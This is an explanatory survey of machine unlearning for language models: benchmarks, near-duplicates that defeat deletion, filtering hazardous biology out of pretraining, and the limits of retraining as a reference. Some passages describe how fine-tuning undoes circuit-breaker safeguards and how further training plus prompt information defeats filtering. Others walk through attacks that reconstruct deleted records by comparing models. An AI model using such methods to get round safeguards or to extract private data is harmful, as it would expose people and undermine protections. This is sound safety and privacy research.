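| News articles | 47.6% | 31.1% |
| Web pages | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| English Wikipedia | 66.4% | 49.6% |

Models retrained without the document reach most of the accuracy of models trained with it. Much of that accuracy comes from grammar and stock phrases, so these averages are weak evidence about knowledge of facts. The gap is probably wider than it would be for a large language model, because these models went through their data 60 times and their accuracy on new documents began to fall after about five passes.

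Documents differ greatly in how much training on them helps a model predict their text. A 1937 news report about job discrimination against Jews, written entirely in capital letters, scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. A report about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension scored 0.28. A bulletin about new stock options scored only 0.04, because the website publishes many such bulletins from one template and changes little more than the company and the prices. If one bulletin were deleted, a model retrained without it would predict its text almost as well as before.

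About 38,000 of the news documents had at least one near-duplicate in the data. Among these, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. A model trained without a document may still have trained on a copy of it. Each copy had a one-in-four chance of being in a model's training data, so if a document had ten copies, about 94% of the models trained without it had trained on at least one copy. In a real deletion, every copy that isn't in the forget set stays in the training data, so for copied documents these scores probably overstate what deletion would remove.

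With the same models, Zhang and colleagues measured how much training on one document improves predictions on another. Two news sites had reported the same salmonella recall of turkey products. Training on one report raised accuracy on that report by 21 points but on the other by less than 4. The strongest effects were between documents with nearly identical text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would also show strong effects between documents that share information but no wording.

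### Deleted passages that come back

Reproducing a passage is harder than predicting each token from the true text before it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested reproduction in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They pretrained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. Liu and colleagues deleted these passages from the data, retrained the model from scratch, and repeated the test. They did the same for the other sizes.

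Liu and colleagues chose these passages because the original models complete all of them. Guessing would practically never get 25 tokens in a row right. The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word, and the share was fairly stable across model sizes.

This deletion removed every exact copy of the 50 tokens but left near-copies in place. For example, it removed a version of the United States Declaration of Independence in which someone had added "(and women)" after "all men", but the remaining text was enough for the model to continue the passage correctly. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the passages the model could still complete, searched the original data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one.

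They also tried stronger filters. The strictest deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage. After this filter, the retrained models still completed about 1% of the passages, or roughly 1,500 for the model with 1.6 billion parameters. Most of these passages were predictable from their openings, such as a list of months or a table of bulk discounts that rise by a dollar per line. An older model trained on different data could often complete them too. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model reproducing distinctive text without a similar source or an obvious pattern.

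The drop from 40% to 1% comes entirely from deleting a longer list of items. Each model was retrained without anything on its own list, so both deletions are perfect. A publisher who asked for the removal of particular files would get something like the 40% result if other sites had reprinted the text with small changes.

Matching short runs of tokens doesn't guarantee a complete list either. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, including a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a blog post about a quantum chip. They made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each text and fine-tuned existing models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on them. They replaced about half the tokens with random ones in some versions and randomised the capitalisation in others, which changes how software splits the text into tokens. No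 version shared a long enough run of tokens with the original to count as a match.

Even the smallest model could reproduce an original text after training on versions with half the tokens replaced, because different tokens were replaced in different versions. Models could generally also reproduce a text from versions with random capitalisation, but mostly failed when the text was cut into short pieces surrounded by random tokens. Larger models were more successful, and one with seven billion parameters needed only a few dozen training steps.

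Liu and colleagues built these artificial datasets from the text they wanted the model to reproduce. But transcripts with spelling mistakes, missing punctuation or lost capital letters differ from their originals in similar ways. A developer who searches for exact phrases when drawing up the forget set could miss these transcripts, and a retrained model could still learn the text from them.

### Real facts and invented facts

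A model can know a fact without reproducing any particular sentence, so benchmarks also test models with questions. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers two kinds of deletion. In one, the forget set is BBC news articles published after August 2023, and the retain set is a larger collection of similar articles. In the other, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about them.

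The models have seven billion parameters. The original model is a base model fine-tuned on both sets, and the retrained model is the same base model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. For the news, Lee and colleagues used Llama 2, which was released before the articles were published. For the novels, they chose a base model whose pretraining data don't contain the books. The retrained model was therefore never trained on the deleted texts themselves, which is unusual for experiments that start from a base model.

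GPT-4 wrote questions about excerpts from the forget set. ROUGE scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares, in the same order, with the correct answer. A second test gives the model the opening of a deleted text and scores its continuation the same way.

| Deleted texts | Test | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Answering questions | 63.9 | 33.1 |
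| BBC news | Continuing the text | 58.4 | 20.8 |
| Harry Potter novels | Answering questions | 59.4 | 28.9 |
| Harry Potter novels | Continuing the text | 99.8 | 14.3 |

On both sets of questions, the retrained model scores about half as high as the original model. Wrong answers also earn points, so this doesn't mean that it still gets half the facts right. One question asks what position the politician Stuart McDonald has been appointed to. The correct answer is "The SNP's new treasurer", so the wrong answer "The SNP's new leader" would have three of the four words right. A guess can therefore score well above zero, and the score to expect from guessing depends on the wording of the questions and answers.

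Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, measured such a level directly. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned two base models on these 4,000 pairs. Neither model could have known anything about the authors before fine-tuning, because they don't exist. The ROUGE scores here measure the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer, from 0 to 1.

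| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

A model with no knowledge of the authors can thus score 0.36 or 0.44. The answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question. For example, one correct answer is that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction. Replacing "historical fiction" with "romance" makes the sentence false but keeps eight of its ten words. A retrained model that has learned this style from answers about the other authors could score higher than the untrained base model while knowing nothing about Montenegro.

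The 0.36 shows that a score near 33 can be compatible with very little knowledge, though it isn't the guessing level for the news questions, because the two benchmarks use different versions of ROUGE and their answers differ in style. The retrained Harry Potter model presumably learned a good deal about the novels, since it was just trained on an encyclopedia about them. But many of the questions concern small details that an encyclopedia may not mention, such as what Aunt Petunia tells her son at breakfast. The model's score doesn't distinguish knowledge of the novels from wording that happens to match the correct answer.

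To reduce this problem, Maini and colleagues also compared the probabilities that a model gives to right and wrong answers. For each question they took a reworded version of the correct answer and several false answers in the same format, and calculated

truth ratio = average of *P*(false answer)^(1/length) / *P*(reworded correct answer)^(1/length).

Taking the nth root of an answer's probability, where n is its number of tokens, keeps long answers from looking improbable just because they are long. If a model has learned the fact, the denominator, which measures the correct answer's probability, is larger and the ratio falls below 1. If the model can't distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones, the ratio should be around 1, unless one answer sounds more natural than the others. Because the correct answer is reworded, memorizing the original sentence is not enough to lower the ratio.

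When Maini and colleagues deleted 20 of the 200 authors, a test easily detected that the ratios for the original and retrained Llama models followed different distributions. If the distributions had been the same, a difference this large would have had a probability of about 2 × 10^-19.

Unlearning can mean removing records or removing knowledge, and when the facts are invented, removing the records does both. As with the random cryptographic key, a model can learn an invented author's birthplace only from the records about that author. A model retrained without them can only guess, although a birthplace is easier to guess than a key.

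Keeping the facts isolated took some care. In their first attempt, Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4 for fictitious authors. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, with a heavy concentration in 1975 and especially in August. Their book titles were full of words like "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model trained on some of these authors could have answered questions about the others by repeating the pattern. For the final version, Maini and colleagues fixed each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and drew words for the book titles from a list of real books.

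Even in a dataset designed for clean deletion, people's attributes are correlated, so some clues about a deleted person must remain. GPT-4 had instructions to choose a name that suits the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, and to use the full name in every question. A retrained model can therefore often guess an author's gender, and sometimes their country of birth, from the name, without any record of that person.

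Maini and colleagues considered the realistic case of a private person mentioned in only one Wikipedia article. A model retrained without that article might well have no information about the person. The researchers doubted that forgetting has a clear meaning for a former president or a pop star, who appears in countless documents. Most hazardous knowledge lies between these cases, and a good result on invented authors provides little evidence about whether unlearning can remove it.

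The difference also affects how benchmarks judge unlearning methods. One of Lee and colleagues' criteria is that the model "should be incapable of responding to questions about the forget set". Yet they report each method's score as a percentage above or below the retrained model's. These standards conflict whenever an article left in the training data reports the same event as a deleted one.

A model unlearned with gradient ascent, which trains it to make the deleted text less likely, scored zero on the news questions. But it also scored zero on questions about the retain set, where the retrained model scored 55.0. Gradient ascent had destroyed the model's ability to answer at all, so a lower score on the forget set does not prove a better deletion.

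Both benchmarks delete only fine-tuning data, but shared facts also survived in the Wikipedia models that Ghosal and colleagues trained from scratch.

### Deleting falsehoods

If the deleted documents contained errors, a successful deletion can make the model's answers more accurate. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as Nelson Mandela's birth in South Africa. They replaced some of these facts with plausible falsehoods, such as Mandela's birth in the United States, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing the false claims. Each false claim appeared about 60 times. They then further trained a language model on the passages, starting from one that could already answer correctly about many of the facts.

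The model before this extra training serves as the reference, because it never saw the false documents. Rezaei and colleagues asked the reference, the corrupted model and the unlearned model the same questions. For each fact, they sampled three answers from each model and counted the model as right if GPT-3.5 accepted at least two.

Here a deletion has to stop the model from saying that Mandela was born in the United States, and it should also restore South Africa as the answer. The unlearning methods received only the corrupted model and the false documents, with no list of correct facts. Gradient ascent and a related method removed the false answers but often failed to restore the true ones. Negative preference optimisation, which lowers the probability of the deleted text more cautiously, restored the true answers in most cases. Rezaei and colleagues found that restoration worked better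 for facts the model had been confident about before the corruption.

Earlier benchmarks checked only whether the false answers were gone, a test that would have rated these methods as similar. Comparison with a clean model distinguishes them because deletion should also reproduce the clean model's knowledge. For a company that wants to undo the effect of poisoned data, the retrained model is therefore a better target than one without that knowledge.

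The false documents did more damage when they also contained correct facts about unrelated subjects, such as countries and historical places. These facts also made the corruption harder to undo. Unlearning worked better when Rezaei and colleagues applied it only to the false statements than when they applied it to whole documents.

### Facts that no document states

Copies and paraphrases at least contain the fact, so a thorough search could in principle find them. Treutlein et al. (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, studied facts that a model has to infer from many training records, none of which contains the answer. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions about it.

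Distances to known cities can determine where the unknown city is. One distance places it somewhere on a circle around a known city. A second leaves two places where the circles cross, and a third usually settles which is right. Each record is harmless by itself, and a filter that looked for the unknown city's name would find nothing. Deleting some of the distances wouldn't hide the city either if at least three useful ones remained.

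The model did this without examples in the prompt or written intermediate reasoning. In other experiments, Treutlein et al. trained models on the results of individual coin flips, and the models could then classify the coin as biased or fair. Models trained only on pairs of numbers *x* and *f*(*x*) could define *f* and calculate its inverse. The ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns.

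Treutlein et al. didn't delete anything, so their results don't show how often a retrained model would recover a deleted fact this way. The model also relied on knowing from pretraining where Paris and the other cities are. But the experiments show that a model can infer an unstated fact this way. If a developer deleted every document that states a step in making a toxin, the remaining documents might still report its ingredients, yields and by-products. Whether a model could work out the missing step from these would depend on the chemistry and on the model.

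### Filtering out a whole subject

Researchers have removed far more than a list of known sources to prevent a model from learning a subject at all. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the data and others on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. For safety reasons, they measured knowledge of these threats with the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, which cover related but less dangerous material. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

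They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter worked the same way in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed only those the classifier also flagged, which came to 4.96% of the documents in that stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

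The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the standard multiple-choice test. The filtered models did worse, but better than guessing. A harder version of the test hides the list of options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. On this version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the filtered models.

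They suspect that a model can partly solve ordinary multiple-choice questions by learning which kinds of answers tend to be correct. That would explain why the two versions disagree. It also means that an above-chance score doesn't prove that a retrained model still knows the subject. The version without visible options leaves less room for this strategy, so it is probably the better measure of knowledge.

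O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. This is a realistic threat for models whose parameters are public, because anyone can train them further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier researchers could usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps.

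O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the added safeguards, which scrambles the model's internal activity when it encounters the hazardous subject. Circuit breaking scored well on the initial tests, in some cases better than filtering. But when they fine-tuned the protected model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the safeguard quickly stopped working. Articles with no relevant biology can't have taught the model the hazardous material, so most of that knowledge must still have been in its parameters. Fine-tuning on the same articles didn't improve the filtered models' scores.

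O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt contained it, as it might if the model were connected to a search engine. This supports the argument of Shumailov and colleagues, who had described the problem without testing it. Circuit breaking gave some protection here, so it complements filtering. None of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt.

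Perfect deletion would produce a filtered model of this kind if the forget set were everything the filter caught. A person or publisher would submit a very different list. In a collection of 100 million documents, 8.42% would be 8.42 million, compared with the developer's 60. Most of the filtered documents don't contain any hazardous fact and were removed because they used the subject's vocabulary. The developer therefore has no reason to expect the scores in *Deep Ignorance* from a certified deletion of the 60 documents.

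In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI considers it encouraging that the models performed well even though filtering removed so much harmless text from their training data. It expects better filters to remove far less harmless text. How much less is unclear, because a narrower filter may also miss more of the knowledge it is meant to remove.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a much weaker effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data for a medium-sized model whose exact size they didn't disclose. On multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%. The filtered model thus kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing (5.8 of 8.7 points). Performance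 on code, prose and general knowledge didn't drop significantly.

The two studies used different data, subjects and tests, so the width of the filter may not explain the whole difference. Part of the remaining 5.8 points may also come from skill at multiple-choice questions. Still, Chen and colleagues ran into a problem that any developer with a forget set will face. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large language model given written instructions. When they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter didn't reduce hazardous knowledge, and the score rose slightly. The researchers suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

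### Fragments inside other documents

Filters that accept or reject whole documents miss short passages on a forbidden subject inside documents about something else. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages in 2019, the model learned some basic French from occasional French sentences in those pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and test a filter that works on individual tokens. They try to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, while preserving knowledge of biology, which is closely related.

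The token filter leaves each document in place but prevents the model from learning to predict its medical tokens. In one variant the model can still read those tokens as context, while in the other a placeholder replaces them. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters this way, and trained others on document-filtered data and on unfiltered data.

The largest models trained on filtered data scored at about the level of guessing on two medical exams, the Indian medical school entrance exam and the United States licensing exam. Their scores on other subjects did not drop noticeably. In a separate test, the models wrote answers to health questions that people often type into search engines. The token-filtered models did about ten times worse on correctness than the unfiltered model, while filtering whole documents reduced correctness less. A model can therefore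 score at about the level of guessing on a medical exam and still give useful answers to a fair number of everyday medical questions.

Rathi and Radford also measured how well the models predict medical articles, and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered one. For the largest models with document filtering, it needs about a thirtieth of the computation the filtered model used. With the stricter token filter, it needs less than 1/7,000.

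The second figure, a factor of 7,000, is less certain than it looks because it must come from extending the trend below the range that Rathi and Radford tested. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as is usual for models of this kind, their smallest model used about 1/900 of the computation of their largest, so no unfiltered model was small enough to confirm the figure. The large advantage over document filtering doesn't depend on the exact number.

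The result suggests that a record can be the wrong unit for deletion requests. The developer who deletes 60 documents about a hazardous fact also loses the harmless text in them, and the fact may still be in the retain set, for example in a footnote in a chemistry textbook. Rathi and Radford's filter could remove the footnote and leave the rest of the textbook. It would still need a classifier that recognises the relevant words, and it wouldn't stop a model from inferring the fact from the words that remain.

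### Results at larger scale

The experiments give conflicting hints about what would happen with larger models. Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering became more effective with scale. But Treutlein et al. found that larger models were more reliable at inferring facts that no document states. Larger models were also better at reconstructing texts from Liu et al.'s garbled copies.

These findings can all be true, because Rathi and Radford compare each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. In their experiments, more computation also improved the filtered models' prediction of medical text, but more slowly. Suppose the prediction error falls in proportion to *C*^-0.05 without filtering and *C*^-0.03 with it, where *C* is the amount of computation. A hundred times more computation then improves the filtered model as much as 100^0.6, or about 16, times more would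 improve the unfiltered one. Measured in computation, the filtered model falls further behind by a factor of about six, but it still predicts medical text better than the smaller filtered model did. A developer who cares whether a model can explain a particular hazardous step has to test the model's abilities directly, because a growing gap to an unfiltered model doesn't measure them.

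## Is the retrained model a sound reference?

A match with the retrained model seems to be enough for people who only want their own records to play no further part in a model. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls the retrained model the "gold standard", and Yoon and colleagues want researchers to test every claim of unlearning against a retrained model or a clearly stated substitute. But the comparison covers only one finished model at a time, takes the deletion requests as given, and does not show what else would have been different if the developer had never had the deleted records.

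### Subtracting one model from another

Suppose a company publishes the total of its employees' salaries. Alice asks the company to delete her record, and it publishes the total again without her salary. Anyone who saw both totals can subtract one from the other and learn Alice's salary, which the first total alone didn't reveal. The deletion was exact, because adding up the remaining salaries from scratch gives the same second total. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, use a similar sum to argue that deletion can expose the record it removes.

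An unlearning certificate doesn't prevent an attacker who has both the original and unlearned models from comparing them to learn about a deleted record. The certificate only compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, but if the record had never been in the data, the original model could have been different too. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that matching retraining determines the outputs but doesn't limit what they reveal, as a privacy guarantee must.

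The subtraction also works on linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of a record's features. Write *x* for the features of the deleted record, with a 1 in first place so that the first weight acts as a constant. Write *r* for the original model's error on that record, meaning the true value minus the prediction. Least-squares training chooses the weights so that the errors, each multiplied by its record's features, add up to zero. The original weights *ŵ* satisfy this condition for all the records, and the retrained weights *w*⁻ satisfy it for the retain set. Subtracting one condition from the other leaves

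*M*(*ŵ* − *w*⁻) = *r* · *x*,

where the matrix *M* contains the sums of the products of features over the retain set.

For example, suppose a retain set has 100 records with a single feature, whose average is 0 and whose average square is 1. Multiplying by *M* then means multiplying by 100. The original model predicts 5 + 1 × feature, and the retrained model predicts 4.98 + 0.94 × feature. The weights differ by 0.02 and 0.06, so the right side of the equation is 2 and 6. The first entry of *x* is always 1, so the error *r* is 2 and the deleted person's feature is 6 / 2 = 3. The original model predicted 8 for that person, so the true value was 8 + 2 = 10, and the attacker now has the whole record even though both models were trained perfectly.

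An attacker without access to the retain set has to estimate *M*, for instance from public data about a similar population, and any error in the estimate carries over to the recovered record. If the developer deletes many records at once, the right side becomes a sum over all of them, and recovering individual records from it is much harder.

The noise in a certified method may not hide the deleted record from someone who has the models from before and after deletion. In the method of Guo and colleagues, someone who has both models and knows the curvature *H* can undo the Newton step and work out *g*, the slope that the record used to contribute. The noise is a random tilt that is the same for both models, so it cancels out. It is only meant to hide the error left after the step, which is much smaller than the step itself.

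Gao and colleagues tested how much such comparisons reveal when the developer retrains from scratch after each deletion. The attacker receives two records, one of which the developer has deleted, and can query the model from before the deletion and the one from after it. The attack identifies the deleted record as the one on which the model's error rose more. Random guessing would be right half the time. With linear regression on house prices and on the progression of diabetes, the attack was right 99.8% of the time. With a small neural network, it was right 80% of the time on house prices and 72% on diabetes. When the network classified wines, the attack was barely better than random guessing.

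In the linear case, an attacker who knows the deleted person's features can also estimate that person's true value. The attacker starts from the original model's prediction and moves further away from the retrained model's prediction. In the worked example, the original model predicts 8 and the retrained model predicts 7.8, and adding ten times the difference to 8 gives the true value of 10. The right multiplier varies from record to record, but even with one fixed multiplier for each dataset, Gao and colleagues cut the average error by about 70% compared with the better of the two models.

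They also recovered whole sentences from a simple language model that predicts each word from the two before it. The attacker lists the three-word sequences that became less likely after the deletion and joins them where they overlap. In 1,000 trials on a collection of about 42,000 pieces of text, this method reproduced 97.3% of the deleted sentences completely and in the right order. The original model alone contains only word statistics for the whole collection, so it is hard to find a particular sentence in it.

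These models were small or simple. Retraining a modern language model might reveal less, because chance differences between two training runs can hide the effect of one document. A deletion method that saves computation by staying close to the original model produces less of this random variation, so it may expose the deleted record more than full retraining would. Gao and colleagues suspected that their attacks would also work on approximate deletion, but did not test this.

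In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021), Min Chen and colleagues had already found that attacks using both the original and retrained models identify a deleted record much better than the usual attacks on the original model alone. Gao and colleagues recount that either publishing only the predicted label or using differential privacy stopped those attacks. That doesn't rule out other attacks, but Gao and colleagues proved that differential privacy with strong enough parameters prevents every attack of this type.

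### When Alice's deletion exposes someone else

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that Alice's deletion request can expose people who didn't ask for anything, even if she accepted the risk when she made it. Suppose a survey publishes the median of five ages, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and takes the lower of the two middle values when the number of records is even. The first median is 40. After Alice, who is 60, withdraws, the new median is 30, which reveals another person's exact age.

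An exact median exposes somebody's age even before any deletion, so they also construct a task that is harmless when done once. A dataset contains numbers from 1 to *n*, possibly with repeats. The operator publishes how many distinct numbers have a frequency that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes this count by at most 1, so a little noise is enough to make a single release differentially private.

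Half of the numbers, chosen at random, have one record each from ordinary participants. The attacker has also contributed 3*n* records of every number, so each frequency initially leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. To find out how many of the numbers 4, 7 and 9 have a record from an ordinary participant, the attacker asks the operator to delete two of the attacker's own records of each. The attacker's remaining records of each number then leave a remainder of 1, so the total leaves a remainder of 2 only if an ordinary participant's record is also present. The attacker can therefore read the answer from the published count. The attacker then has one more record of each number deleted, which restores the original remainders, and asks about a different selection.

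With enough answers, the attacker can reconstruct nearly all the ordinary participants' data unless the noise is on the order of √*n*. This version requires the attacker to control far more records than everyone else together. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues also prove that for another task, the number of records the attacker controls only has to grow with the dataset, however slowly. Retraining can't prevent the attack, because any method that keeps its answers accurate after each deletion gives the attacker the same information. Matching retraining therefore cannot serve as a general guarantee of privacy, though the task is artificial and the result doesn't mean that ordinary models leak this much.

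Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose instead that someone who sees the first output and then requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining records beyond what the first output and the deleted values already imply. Publishing a sum meets this requirement, unlike publishing a median, because anyone who knows the old total and Alice's salary can calculate the new total. The requirement deliberately does not protect Alice herself.

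Kaplan and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring both that the whole sequence of outputs be differentially private and that every output after a deletion have the distribution it would have had if the record had never arrived. They show that a running count can meet both requirements. The operator divides time into blocks (the whole period, its halves, its quarters and so on) and draws one random number for each block. Each release is the current count plus the random numbers of the few blocks that together cover the time so far. With 1,024 releases, each release uses at most 11 blocks, and the ε for the entire sequence is at most 22 times the ε of one noisy count. Independent noise for every release could bring the total to 1,024 times. The random numbers don't depend on the data, so releases after a deletion contain no trace of the deleted record.

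The same approach works for other sums, for histograms and for some forms of clustering. In other tasks, it reduces accuracy. For example, a private algorithm can count distinct values very accurately on easy data, but Kaplan and colleagues prove that one that also tracks deletions in this way can't. They do not offer a construction for neural networks.

### Requests that depend on the model

People sometimes ask for deletion because of what a model did, for instance because it repeated their phone number. Most certificates don't account for this. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, for example, assumes that requests are independent of all released models.

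Sharded retraining can produce a result that is easy to tell apart from fresh retraining, even when the developer carries out every deletion correctly. Suppose a developer randomly assigns each of 40 records to one of two shards, trains a model on each shard, and publishes both models. A user works out which records are in shard 1 by comparing how well the models fit them, and gets all of those records deleted. The 20 or so remaining records are all in shard 2. If the developer had started over with a new random assignment, the chance of 20 records all landing in shard 2 would have been about one in a million.

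*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by using differential privacy to limit how much the published outputs reveal about the developer's random choices, so that users can't base their requests on those choices. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) explains that the guarantee requires the current models, with high probability over the requests, to be distributed almost like models freshly trained on the remaining data. It covers only the current models, not the other information the system stores, and it assumes that the number of requests is fixed in advance.

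A developer could also choose a different reference, an imagined retraining that keeps the original shard assignments. The 20 surviving records are then in shard 2 in both cases, and the mismatch disappears. Cohen, Smith and colleagues make the same distinction for a randomised data structure. When requests depend on earlier outputs, its guarantee still holds if the comparison run reuses the same random numbers, but not if it draws new ones.

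They also give an example in which a tiny δ offers no protection. A system publishes a random 128-bit code when it starts. If the first request contains that code, the system secretly logs everything that follows. Otherwise it keeps nothing. If the requests are chosen before the code is published, the chance of a match is 2^-128, so the system meets the usual guarantee with a δ of about that size. But anyone who has read the code can copy it into the first request and switch on the log.

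Full retraining avoids all these failures, but it can still leak information about a deleted record through the choice of deletion requests. Chourasia and Shah pointed this out in 2023, and Cohen, Kohen and colleagues illustrate it with a public message board. Suppose someone requests the deletion of Alice's record, and then of Bob's if her message mentioned Bob or Charlie's if it didn't. Someone who arrives later, knows this rule and sees that Bob is gone but Charlie is still there can conclude that Alice mentioned Bob. Rebuilding the system from the remaining records doesn't help, because the choice of which records remain depends on what Alice wrote.

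Chourasia and Shah therefore require more than a match with retraining. One must be able to simulate the output after Alice's deletion without her record, no matter how someone chooses the requests. This rules out the trick above, but also any public message board and even an exact running sum. The simulation may use everyone else's records, so the requirement isn't designed to protect those people either.

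Cohen, Smith and colleagues respond that deletion should give Alice control over what the company does with her data, without promising that nobody will remember it. After her request, the company's stored state must be explainable by its dealings with everyone else, as they actually happened, even if Alice influenced them. If Bob has copied Alice's message into his own post, the company may keep that post. Likewise, a request that someone chose after reading her message counts as that person's own act.

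This is a reasonable reply to a person who objects to the company's use of their data, but it doesn't help someone whose secret is now in Bob's post or in the pattern of who has left. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) treats that pattern as something an observer sees in addition to the remaining data, and argues that a deletion guarantee should limit what both reveal together.

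### Settings, filters and generated text

Retraining keeps the developer's settings, but the developer may have used the forget set to choose them. Suppose the developer tried eight learning rates and kept the one that gave the best results on all the data. Without the deleted records, a different rate might have done best. The retrained model still uses the original rate, so the deleted records have influenced it.

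This influence is small, since a choice among eight options can carry at most three bits of information. A filter can carry much more. The developer with the 60 hazardous documents might use them to train a classifier that searches for similar texts. That classifier could find some of the 40 missed documents, so a developer concerned about safety has good reason to keep it. A publisher who has withdrawn permission for the 60 documents may object, because the company is still using something it learned from them. A certificate for the language model doesn't cover the classifier.

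Generated data can carry the influence of a record even if they don't resemble it. In the regression example, the original model predicts 5 + 1 × feature. Suppose the developer uses it to label two new inputs, 0 and 1, as 5 and 6. A second model trained on these two pairs also learns 5 + 1 × feature. The developer is then asked to delete the person with feature 3 and value 10, but the second model's training data don't contain that record. Retraining the second model on its own data changes nothing, so an exact-unlearning guarantee for it holds trivially. Yet the second model is identical to the original, including the effect of the deleted person. Anyone who compares it with the retrained first model can recover that person's record by the same subtraction as before.

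Two answers completely determine a model with two weights. They would reveal very little about a network with billions of parameters, so the example doesn't indicate how much of a deleted document a language model passes on through its output, which has to be measured. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing unlearned models for abilities derived from the deleted data, because a model can output nothing about the deleted texts and still have those abilities.

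The obvious repair is to treat the whole process as the training algorithm. Retraining would then mean choosing the learning rate, rebuilding the filters and generating the text again, all without the forget set. The definition of Ginart and colleagues allows this, since their *A* can stand for any procedure, but retraining then takes more work and the developer must record which products depended on which data. The definition by Cohen, Smith and colleagues also covers everything a company stores, including its filters and generated text, but excludes what has already reached other people. If users post a model's answers on the web and the company later collects those pages, the text counts as other people's data, like Bob's copy of Alice's message.

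Regulators have sometimes demanded more than a retrained model. The United States Federal Trade Commission ordered models deleted in its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-sharing company, covered users' photos and also any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information collected from users, according to the law firm Skadden (2021). Under such an order, it isn't enough to show that the model barely depends on any one person.

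A model trained with differential privacy can meet an unlearning guarantee without any deletion step. Cohen, Smith and colleagues accept this for individual requests, because each person's data has almost no influence to remove. But if every person in the dataset asks for deletion, the company can keep a model that works as well as before, whereas retraining on the empty retain set would produce a useless one. They argue that differential privacy should not shield a company from an order like the one against Everalbum, which aims to take away the benefit of improperly collected data. Other researchers have called differential privacy the "gold standard" for this purpose. The two sides disagree about whether a company that has wronged thousands of people owes something to each of them separately or has to give up what it gained from all of them.

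### Training in stages

The comparison also depends on the order of the training stages, which can change both the original model and the retrained one. Language models usually go through several stages, such as pretraining on web text, further training on a particular subject, and training to follow instructions.

A model with one parameter can show this. The parameter starts at 0, and each training stage moves it halfway toward the value that best fits that stage's data. The best-fitting value is 0 for collection P, 4 for collection Q, and 12 for the forget set. Two developers train on the same three collections in different orders.

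| Order of stages | Parameter after each stage | Retrained without the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| forget set, P, Q | 6, 3, 3.5 | 0, 2 |
| Q, forget set, P | 2, 7, 3.5 | 2, 1 |

Both developers end up with 3.5, but retraining gives 2 for the first and 1 for the second. An unlearning method that receives only the finished model and the forget set has the same input in both cases, so it can't match retraining for both. If it returns a single value, it must be off by at least 0.5 for one of the developers. Giving it P and Q wouldn't help unless it also receives their order.

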